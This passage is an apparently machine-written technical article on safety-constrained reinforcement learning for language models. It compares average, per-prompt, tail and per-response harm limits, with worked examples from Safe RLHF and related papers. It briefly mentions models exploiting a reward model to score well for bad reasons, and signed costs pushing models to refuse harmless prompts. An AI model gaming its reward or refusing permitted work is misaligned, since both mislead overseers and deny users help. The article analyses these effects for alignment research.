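# Average and per-response safety constraints in reinforcement learning for language models

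## How a language model is trained under a safety constraint

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping some measure of its harmfulness under a fixed limit. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It combines two older ideas, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constrained optimization. RLHF uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. Constrained optimization is the mathematics of maximizing one quantity while keeping another within bounds.

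A chat assistant trained to refuse everything would do almost no harm, but it would be useless. Developers instead set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it. The limit can apply to harm averaged over all prompts and responses, harm on each prompt, harm in the worst share of responses, or the harm of every single response. An average limit allows some harmful responses that a per-response limit forbids. Most of the training method is the same for all four limits. It is easiest to understand with the average limit, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes as widely adopted.

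### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a *policy*, so a language model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. For example, a model asked how to pick a lock might put 70% of its probability on explanations in various wordings and 30% on refusals, and training changes these percentages.

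To know which way to shift them, the training algorithm needs a score for each response, and developers usually get it from comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, so that differences between scores predict the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

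Under the Bradley-Terry model of preference, a lead of 2 points predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and zero has no special meaning. This is harmless when the aim is only to prefer better responses to worse ones, but it becomes a serious problem when someone wants to impose a limit.

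The reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and hard training against it tends to produce responses that score well for bad reasons. RLHF guards against this with the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

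Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the same samples. If training raises a response's probability from 2% to 10%, the log ratio is about 1.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that response is about 0.16 reward points. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

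### A separate score for harm

A team could ask annotators which response is better overall and train a single reward model to account for both helpfulness and harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *Safe RLHF* with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other starts to lay out a plan. The second is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but it is far more harmful. An annotator who must give a single verdict has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the next annotator may weigh them differently. The resulting scores already combine the two, so the team cannot later tighten the limit on harm without also changing the measure of helpfulness.

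Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harm. Annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harm rankings and safety labels train a *cost model* $c(x,y)$.

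Rankings alone would not be enough for the cost model, because its output has to mean something next to a limit. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The rankings would fit just as well if every cost on one prompt moved up by 5 and every cost on another moved down by 5, and an average of such numbers across prompts would tell the team very little. The cost model's loss function (the quantity that fitting makes small) supplies the missing anchor with a second term:

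$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In this formula $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is the reward model's pairwise loss with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The second is a classification loss that pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below. An unsafe response adds about 0.13 to this second term if its cost is $+2$ and about 2.13 if its cost is $-2$.

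Dai and colleagues show that the classification term is a Bradley-Terry comparison. They assign a cost of zero to an imagined response $y_0$ that sits exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The probability that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(c(x,y) - 0)$, which is the expression in the loss for an unsafe response. No one has to write $y_0$, because the safety label already records which side of the boundary each response falls on. On every prompt, a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless, to the extent that the fitted model gets the labels right. Although the loss fixes the zero point, it doesn't fix the spacing between costs, so a response at $+4$ ranks as more harmful than one at $+1$ but is not necessarily four times as harmful.

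### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent in a given state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A *constrained MDP* adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold, and allows only policies whose expected total costs stay at or below each threshold. The goal is to find the allowed policy with the highest expected reward.

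Language fits this frame in two ways. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, take it token by token: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token attached. Lambert describes the coarser view usual in RLHF, where the prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends there. For a single exchange the two give the same totals, because the reward and cost models score only the finished response and RLHF usually does not discount later tokens. The one-action view makes the *expected-cost constraint* short to write:

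$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

The number $\tau$ is the *threshold*. Safe RLHF writes the same constraint as $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$, so $d = -\tau$, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter.

### From a penalty to a multiplier

The obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract a weighted harm cost $c$ from the reward $r$, for example by training on $r - 2c$. This needs no new theory, but the team cannot directly tell which weight will yield the level of harm it has promised, so it has to train, measure, and try again. The right weight can also change during training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty for another penalty, on the size of policy updates, where a single coefficient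 rarely suits different problems or even one problem from start to finish.

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and makes the weight adjustable. It also charges only for the excess over the threshold:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called the *multiplier*. If a policy is over the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If a policy is within the limit, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where the penalty is zero and only the ordinary objective remains. So the policy with the highest worst-case value of $L$ over $\lambda$ is the best policy that respects the limit, and the original problem becomes a search over $\pi$ and $\lambda$ with no separate constraint.

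The search is manageable because a fixed $\lambda$ gives back ordinary RLHF, with the net reward $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the best policy for that $\lambda$ in closed form:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

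The best policy raises or lowers each response's probability under the reference policy according to the response's net reward. The value of $L$ at this best policy is the *dual function*, $g(\lambda)$.

In a toy example, one prompt has two possible responses: a full answer with reward 2 and cost $+1$, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost $-1$. The reference policy gives each response half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the threshold is 0.

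| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Share of full answers | Expected cost | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 | 1.43 |

Chittepu and colleagues prove that expected cost never rises as the multiplier increases. How quickly it falls depends on how much costs vary among the responses to a prompt. If every available response has the same cost, the multiplier has no effect on the policy. They also show that the slope of $g$ equals $\tau$ minus the expected cost, so $g$ is lowest where the policy just meets the limit, here at $\lambda = 1$. The policy at that point satisfies the average limit while giving the harmful answer half the time.

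### When the theory applies

Three results from constrained optimization recur throughout the literature on these methods, and the toy case illustrates each of them.

*Slater's condition* requires at least one strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the threshold. With the threshold at 0, a policy that always refuses has an expected cost of $-1$, which is 1 below the threshold. With the threshold at $-1$, the same policy meets the limit exactly and no other policy meets it, so the condition fails. The multiplier $\lambda$ then has no finite value to converge to, because the share of full answers reaches zero only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states the condition with an explicit margin $\rho$, for a constraint that sets a minimum for a second reward. For teams that have only estimated rewards,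 the paper adds a check that some policy still meets the minimum after a deduction for estimation error.

*Strong duality* means that the lowest value of $g$ equals the best value the constrained problem can reach, so solving for the multiplier also solves the original problem. The lowest value in the table is 1.00, which matches a direct calculation. An even split earns an average reward of 1 and incurs no KL penalty, since it is the reference policy. Strong duality holds under Slater's condition because a blend of two policies is also a policy, the expected cost of the blend is the same blend of their costs, and the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, with a single peak. This argument assumes that the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. A real policy is a neural network, and blending the weights of two networks does not generally blend their policies. Strong duality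 therefore describes the problem as posed more closely than it describes the training run.

*Complementary slackness* says that at the solution either the constraint is tight or the multiplier is zero:

$$\lambda^\star \big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big) = 0$$

*Slack* is the amount by which a policy's expected cost falls below the threshold. If the threshold in the toy case is raised to 0.9, the unconstrained policy, with an expected cost of 0.76, already complies with 0.14 of slack. The correct multiplier is then zero, and training reduces to ordinary RLHF with no pressure against harm. A positive multiplier gives the rate at which the best achievable value rises as the threshold rises. At the original threshold of 0, $\lambda^\star$ is 1, and raising the threshold to 0.1 increases the best achievable value from 1 to about 1.095, close to one unit of value per unit of permitted cost.

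### The algorithms that update the policy

A real model has too many possible responses to list in such a table. Training instead alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the threshold and lowering it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this *primal-dual* scheme as the standard one. Improving the policy requires a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and two are common.

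Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses and compares their scores with the predictions of a second network, the value function. The difference is the *advantage*, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep each update small, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, which was 20% in the version that scored best in Schulman and colleagues' tests.

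Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty still moves the policy (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). According to the analysis in *Safety as a Budget* (2026), when the score is the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, this standardization cancels the multiplier $\lambda$ before it reaches the policy's update.

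## What an average limit and a per-response limit each allow

A policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint and still give harmful answers half the time, as in the toy case with one prompt. Whether that is a failure depends on what the team meant to promise. Promising that a model does little harm on average leads to a different constraint and a different best policy than promising that it never gives a harmful answer.

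### Four limits and how they compare

In the conditions below, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that prompts come from, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$ |
| Expected cost on each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$ for every prompt $x$ |
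| Probability or tail | $P(c(x,y) > \tau) \le \delta$, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(c) \le \tau$ |
| Every response | $c(x,y) \le \tau$ for every $x$ and every $y$ with $\pi(y \mid x) > 0$ |

The expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over all prompts and responses, while the *per-prompt constraint* limits the average for each prompt separately. A probability limit caps how often the cost exceeds $\tau$. A tail limit caps the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The *per-response constraint* limits the cost of each response, without averaging.

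If no response has a cost above $\tau$, no average over responses does either, so the per-response constraint implies all the others. The per-prompt constraint implies the expected-cost constraint for the same reason. The tail limit also implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average over the worst cases is at least as high as the average over all of them. It implies a probability limit too, because if a share $\alpha$ or more of the cases had costs above $\tau$, the worst $\alpha$ would all be above $\tau$, and so would their average.

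A probability limit does not limit the average cost. If 1% of responses have a cost of +2,000 and the rest have a cost of −10, the harm rate is only 1% but the mean cost is about +10. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) objects to probability limits because they count all violations the same, so a rare one can be arbitrarily bad.

A tail limit that pools all prompts is neither stricter nor looser than a limit on the average for each prompt. If a prompt makes up one in a thousand, the policy could always answer it harmfully and barely change the average of the worst 5% of all cases. But the average for a prompt can be zero while a quarter of the responses to it are harmful, which a limit on the worst 5% would catch. If the tail limit applies to each prompt separately, the limits can be ranked from strictest to loosest: on every response, on the worst share of responses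 to each prompt, on the average for each prompt, and on the average over all prompts and responses.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits a policy's costs relative to those of a reference policy instead of using a fixed threshold. It compares the two policies' whole cost distributions under a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained policy should exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference does. How much harm this permits depends on how harmful the reference policy is.

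All of these limits apply to single responses, but a conversation contains many. If 1% of responses are harmful and the responses are independent, a conversation of 50 responses has a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful response. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) call an agent $(1-\delta)$-safe if it stays inside the safe set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that an agent meets this definition on a task with a fixed number of steps if its average chance of an unsafe step is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any harm in a 50-response conversation at or below 5%, it is therefore enough to keep the average chance of harm per response at or below 0.1%.

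### How Safe RLHF came to use an average

The expected-cost constraint was not the goal that Dai and colleagues started from. They first wrote the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\; \text{for all } x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

and described this as their primary goal. They then replaced the constraint with $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$, because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is "not straightforward using RL methods".

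Reinforcement learning works from samples, which can disprove a claim about every response but can't prove it. A team that draws 3,000 responses and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. A per-response limit is also hard to use in the policy update, because PPO and GRPO estimate how an average score changes as the policy changes, and "every response is safe" is not an average. Peng and colleagues consider projecting the policy onto the set of safe policies instead, but judge that this could be infeasible because it means searching an enormous space of possible responses with a cost function that has no explicit form.

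Paternain and colleagues face the same obstacle with probability limits for agents that move through physical space. Such an agent can estimate from experience how often it leaves the safe set, but it has no direct way to optimize its policy against that probability. They therefore write the probability as the expectation of an indicator, a variable equal to 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle that expectation.

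Safe RLHF instead limits the expected value of a signed cost. Dai and colleagues introduce $d$ to control the probability of generating harmful responses, but the constraint only requires the mean cost to be at most $-d$. Raising $d$ will usually reduce harm, but the value of $d$ does not determine the harm rate. Several later methods also start from the expected-cost problem. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original problem, which limits the cost of each response, and argues that even small violations may carry significant risks in safety-critical uses.

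### When safe responses offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues use the term *safety compensation* for when the negative costs of safe responses offset the positive costs of harmful ones in a signed average. In their smallest example, a model answers two prompts, and its responses have costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies an average limit of zero even though one response is harmful. They call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is zero or less, and "critically safe" if every response has a cost of zero or less. Every critically safe model is also expected safe, but the model in the example is expected safe without being critically safe.

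The same thing happens in real training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on prompts where its mean cost was already below zero but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the expected-cost constraint did not improve safety further. Near the end, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe, compared with a few responses per batch when they penalized every violation.

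Finished models have the same gap. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes an Alpaca-7B model trained to limit expected cost. On Peng and colleagues' test prompts, that model's mean cost was −8.32, far below a limit of zero, yet 19% of its responses had positive costs. The smaller Llama 3.2-3B, trained with Safe RLHF, had a mean cost of −6.92, and 23% of its responses were harmful. In each case the same cost model produced both the mean and the harm rate, so a disagreement between two judges can't explain the gap.

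A signed average bounds the harm rate only if something else bounds the costs. Suppose no response costs less than $-m$. Adding $m$ to every cost makes them all non-negative, and Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with a small mean cannot often be large) then gives

$$P\big(c(x,y) \ge a\big) \le \frac{\tau + m}{a + m}$$

If the lowest possible cost is −10 and harmful responses cost at least 5, an average limit of 0 allows up to two thirds of responses to be harmful. If harmful responses can have costs just above zero, this share can approach 100%. The maximum share also rises as the safest responses get lower costs, because a refusal scored at −20 offsets twice as much harm as one scored at −10.

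The *rectified cost* $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$ counts every safe response as zero, so safe responses cannot offset harmful ones. If $\mathbb{E}[c^+] \le \tau$, then for any $a > 0$, at most a share $\tau/a$ of responses can cost $a$ or more. With $\tau = 0.1$, at most 2% of responses can cost 5 or more, and at most 10% can cost 1 or more. The bound does not limit the share of responses that are harmful, since every response could cost 0.01.

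To penalize every response that exceeds the limit, a penalty must set negative costs to zero before averaging, so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages first, using a penalty on $\max(\mathbb{E}[c], 0)$, which is zero whenever the mean cost is within the limit. In Peng and colleagues' two-answer example, that penalty is zero even though $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$ is 2.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* accordingly describes its safety as holding in expectation, not per sample.

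Offsetting can also happen within a single response when a system scores the text as it is generated. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks the remaining safety budget and assumes that costs are never negative, so the accumulated cost cannot fall and a harmless ending cannot make up for a harmful beginning.

A team can limit the harm rate directly by using an indicator cost, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The average of this cost is the harm rate, so a threshold of 0.05 means that at most 5% of responses are harmful. *Safety as a Budget* argues that operators state their requirements this way, as rates of harmful assistance and wrongful refusal. Instead of 0 or 1, it uses a scorer's estimated probability of harm, whose average matches the true rate only if the scorer's errors cancel out.

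### Which harmful responses survive an average limit

The closed form for the best policy under an expected-cost constraint shows which harmful responses remain. For a fixed prompt and a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that sum to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

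The textbook derivation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for the case without a cost, adds a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. It then sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta + \nu = 0$$

The terms $-\beta + \nu$ are the same for every response to the prompt, so they only affect the normalization. Solving for the policy gives the closed form from Chittepu and colleagues, $\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big((r - \lambda c)/\beta\big)$. Wachi and colleagues split the exponential in two:

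$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the optimal policy for ordinary RLHF, which places no limit on harm. The constraint reweights that policy's responses by an exponential factor that shrinks as a response's cost rises. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, the constraint never reduces a response's probability to zero.

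It is easiest to see which responses survive by comparing a harmful response $y_h$ with a safe response $y_s$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(r_h - r_s) - \lambda\,(c_h - c_s)}{\beta}\right)$$

A harmful response stays common if the reference policy often produced it, the reward model scores it well above the safe alternatives, and the cost model scores it only slightly worse. If the reference policy gives a harmful and a safe response equal probability, the harmful one is more likely after training when its extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost.

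How evenly the harm spreads across prompts depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. A net lead of half a point makes one response 1.6 times as likely as another when $\beta$ is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.05. With a small $\beta$, the best policy therefore tends to answer some prompts harmfully almost every time and others almost never. An average harm rate of 5% could mean a 5% risk on every prompt, or near-certain harm on one prompt in twenty.

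The ratio contains only differences between the costs of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every cost on one prompt does not change the policy at a given $\lambda$. It does change the average cost, which changes $\lambda$ and therefore the policy on every prompt. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence by requiring the trained policy's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a set margin. A shift on one prompt then moves both averages equally and cancels out. Under a per-response limit, a shift can still change whether a response counts as safe or harmful.

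With a signed cost, the discount also shifts the policy among responses that are all safe. Suppose a harmless question has a full answer with cost −3 and a refusal with cost −9. At $\lambda = 0.42$ and $\beta = 1$, the constraint multiplies the refusal's probability relative to the answer's by about 12, compared with reward alone. The refusal makes nobody safer, but it lowers the average cost and so leaves room under the limit for harmful responses elsewhere.

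An indicator cost keeps the relative probabilities of safe responses the same as in ordinary RLHF. The drawback is that it does the same for harmful responses, so an insult and working instructions for a weapon become rarer by the same factor. A rectified cost also preserves the relative probabilities of safe responses, but it reduces the probability of severe harms more than mild ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a harmful response with cost 8 ends up 3% as likely as an otherwise equal one with cost 1. This is an improvement only if the cost scores track severity, which the Safe RLHF cost model does not guarantee.

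### The best policy when every response must be safe

Under a per-response limit, the derivation is the same except that harmful responses must have probability zero. Let $S(x)$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with cost at or below the threshold. Summing only over this set, the best policy is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(S(x) \mid x)} & \text{if } y \in S(x) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

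where $\pi_0(S(x) \mid x)$ is the total probability that ordinary RLHF's best policy gives to safe responses. In other words, take the unconstrained optimum, delete the harmful responses and rescale what is left. Kim and colleagues reach the same result by setting the reward of every harmful response to minus infinity. They need one assumption, that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some fixed positive probability $\delta$ on every prompt. Without any safe response on a prompt, there would be nothing to rescale.

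This formula has no multiplier, and a response's cost matters only in whether it is above or below the threshold. When every available response to a prompt is safe, the policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF. A positive multiplier on a signed cost would have pushed the policy toward refusing that prompt.

The formula also shows that we can sample exactly from $\pi^\star$ by drawing responses from the ordinary RLHF optimum and discarding harmful ones until a safe one appears. An unconstrained model with a perfect filter would therefore match the best model trained under the per-response limit, but it would need extra sampling.

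The price in the training objective is also easy to compute. On each prompt, the limit lowers the best achievable reward minus KL penalty by

$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_0(S(x) \mid x)}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the per-response limit lowers the objective by 0.01 on a prompt where 99% of the unconstrained policy's responses are safe, and by 2.1 on a prompt where 12% are safe. The limit barely lowers the objective on prompts where the model already behaves well, and most of the reduction comes from prompts where the most rewarded answers are harmful.

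### The same two prompts under each limit

All the limits can be compared using a small extension of Peng and colleagues' example. Two prompts are equally common, and $\beta$ is 1. Every response to prompt A has cost −10. Prompt B has a safe response with reward 0 and cost −2, and a harmful response with reward 2 and cost +5. The reference policy gives each of B's two responses half the time.

| Limit | Harmful share on B | Average reward on B | Multiplier |
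|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost over both prompts ≤ 0 | 88% | 1.76 | 0 |
| Mean cost on each prompt ≤ 0 | 28.6% | 0.57 | 0.42 on B, 0 on A |
| Harm rate over both prompts ≤ 5% | 10% | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of cases ≤ 0 | 5.7% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Every response ≤ 0 | 0% | 0 | no finite value |

With no limit, the best policy answers B harmfully $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%, of the time. The mean cost on B is then about +4.2, but A brings the overall mean down to about −2.9. The expected-cost constraint is therefore slack, its multiplier is zero, and the constrained policy is the same as the unconstrained one. Even if the policy *always* answered B harmfully, the overall mean would be −2.5, so no reward model could make this constraint bind.

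This result depends on the mix of prompts. Once prompts like A make up about 30% of the training set, the average limit has no effect on B. A team that adds harmless prompts to its training data for a good reason could therefore unintentionally disable its safety constraint.

The per-prompt limit applies to B separately from A. A harmful share $p$ of responses to B satisfies the limit when $5p - 2(1-p) \le 0$, so $p$ can be at most $2/7$, or 28.6%. At that share, the odds of a harmful response to a safe one are 2 to 5, so $e^{2 - 7\lambda} = 0.4$ and $\lambda$ is about 0.42. Hounie and colleagues' formulation likewise gives each training sample its own multiplier, whereas an average limit uses a single multiplier for all of them. Safety compensation can still occur between responses to the same prompt. If the safe response to B had a cost of −10 instead of −2, the permitted harmful share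 would rise to two thirds.

For the harm-rate budget, the cost is 1 for the harmful response and 0 for everything else. Prompt A uses none of the 5%, so up to 10% of the responses to B can be harmful. At that limit, the odds of a harmful response to B are 1 to 9, so $e^{2-\lambda} = 1/9$ and $\lambda \approx 4.2$. Safe responses no longer offset harmful ones, but harmless prompts still dilute the rate. If prompts like B made up less than about 5.7% of the mix, this budget would be slack too, and the policy would again answer them harmfully 88% of the time. *Safety as a Budget* avoids this dilution by averaging harm over only harmful prompts and refusals over only benign prompts.

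The tail limit applies to the worst tenth of all responses, which all come from B. Within that tenth, two and a half safe responses at −2 offset one harmful response at +5. Harmful responses can therefore make up two sevenths of the tenth, or 5.7% of the responses to B.

The multipliers in the table can't be compared directly because each multiplies a different quantity. A multiplier of 0.42 on a cost gap of 7 reduces the harmful response's lead by 2.9 points, while a multiplier of 4.2 on an indicator reduces it by 4.2 points. A large $\lambda$ in a training log is therefore not, by itself, evidence of strong pressure against harm.

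The limits also differ in how much they reduce helpfulness. The average reward on B falls from 1.76 to 0 as the limits tighten. All of that reward came from the harmful answer, so losing it is intended. But if the cost model had wrongly marked a good answer as harmful, the per-response limit would have removed it completely too.

### Why the harmful share never reaches zero

A language model cannot exactly represent the policy in the last row of the table. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every finite score a positive probability. Every string of tokens, including every harmful one, therefore has some chance of appearing. Training can make that chance extremely small but not zero. Sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens do set some probabilities to exactly zero, but they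 select tokens by probability, regardless of harm.

Kim and colleagues prove that as the penalty on harmful responses goes to infinity, the best penalized policy converges to the per-response optimum. Ji and colleagues define an infinite penalty for exhausting the safety budget, but use a large finite number in practice. They prove that their method is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability approaching one. This proof applies to an ideal solution of their problem, which the working system only approximates. In their tests, the system produced safe responses 91.04% of the time on Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time on Beaver-7B-v3, a model that had already had safety training.

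A per-response limit causes a similar difficulty for the multiplier. Peng and colleagues prove that a per-response limit of zero is equivalent to the average constraint $\mathbb{E}[c^+] \le 0$, because a non-negative quantity averages to zero only if it is zero with probability one. This constraint has the form of the expected-cost constraints used in primal-dual training, but it fails Slater's condition because no policy can have a negative average of non-negative numbers.

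Since the proof of strong duality in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) relies on that condition, Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality is very likely to fail for strict constraints. In the two-prompt example, what fails is somewhat narrower. With the rectified cost on B alone, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{2 - 5\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

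As $\lambda$ grows, this falls toward $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about −0.69, which is also the best value that the per-response limit allows. There is therefore no duality gap, but no finite multiplier attains the minimum, so the multiplier should be expected to keep rising during training. Chittepu and colleagues restrict their search for $\lambda$ to a bounded interval partly because the best $\lambda$ need not be finite.

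A small positive threshold restores Slater's condition. Wachi and colleagues bound the best multiplier in terms of the margin $\xi$ by which some strictly safe policy beats the threshold:

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{R(\pi^\star) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

Here $R$ is expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^\star$ is the best policy within the limit, and $\bar\pi$ is the strictly safe policy. With a rectified cost, a policy that always gives the safe answer has a margin equal to the threshold, so the bound is not finite when the threshold is zero.

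The actual multiplier grows much more slowly than one might expect from a bound with $\xi$ in the denominator. On prompt B, a threshold of 0.5 on the mean rectified cost allows 10% harm and requires $\lambda = 0.84$. A threshold of 0.05 allows 1% and requires 1.32, and a threshold of 0.005 allows 0.1% and requires 1.78. Each tenfold reduction in harm adds about 0.46 to the multiplier. If training could find the best policy at every $\lambda$, reducing the harm rate from one in ten to one in a thousand would only about double the multiplier.

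## Choosing the cost scale and the threshold

Depending on the cost scale, a threshold of 0.05 can mean one harmful response in twenty or have no clear interpretation. A team therefore has to choose the scale before the threshold. Prompt B from the previous example shows the difference. Its safe response has reward 0 and cost −2, its harmful response has reward 2 and cost +5, the reference policy gives each with probability 1/2, and $\beta$ is 1.

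### What the threshold limits on each scale

If a share $p$ of the responses to B are harmful, the mean signed cost is $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$. A threshold $\tau$ on that mean therefore allows

$$p \le \frac{\tau + 2}{7}$$

A threshold of 0 allows a policy to give the harmful response up to 28.6% of the time, as before, and a threshold of −1 allows up to 14.3%. Only a policy that never gives the harmful response meets a threshold of −2, and no policy meets a lower one.

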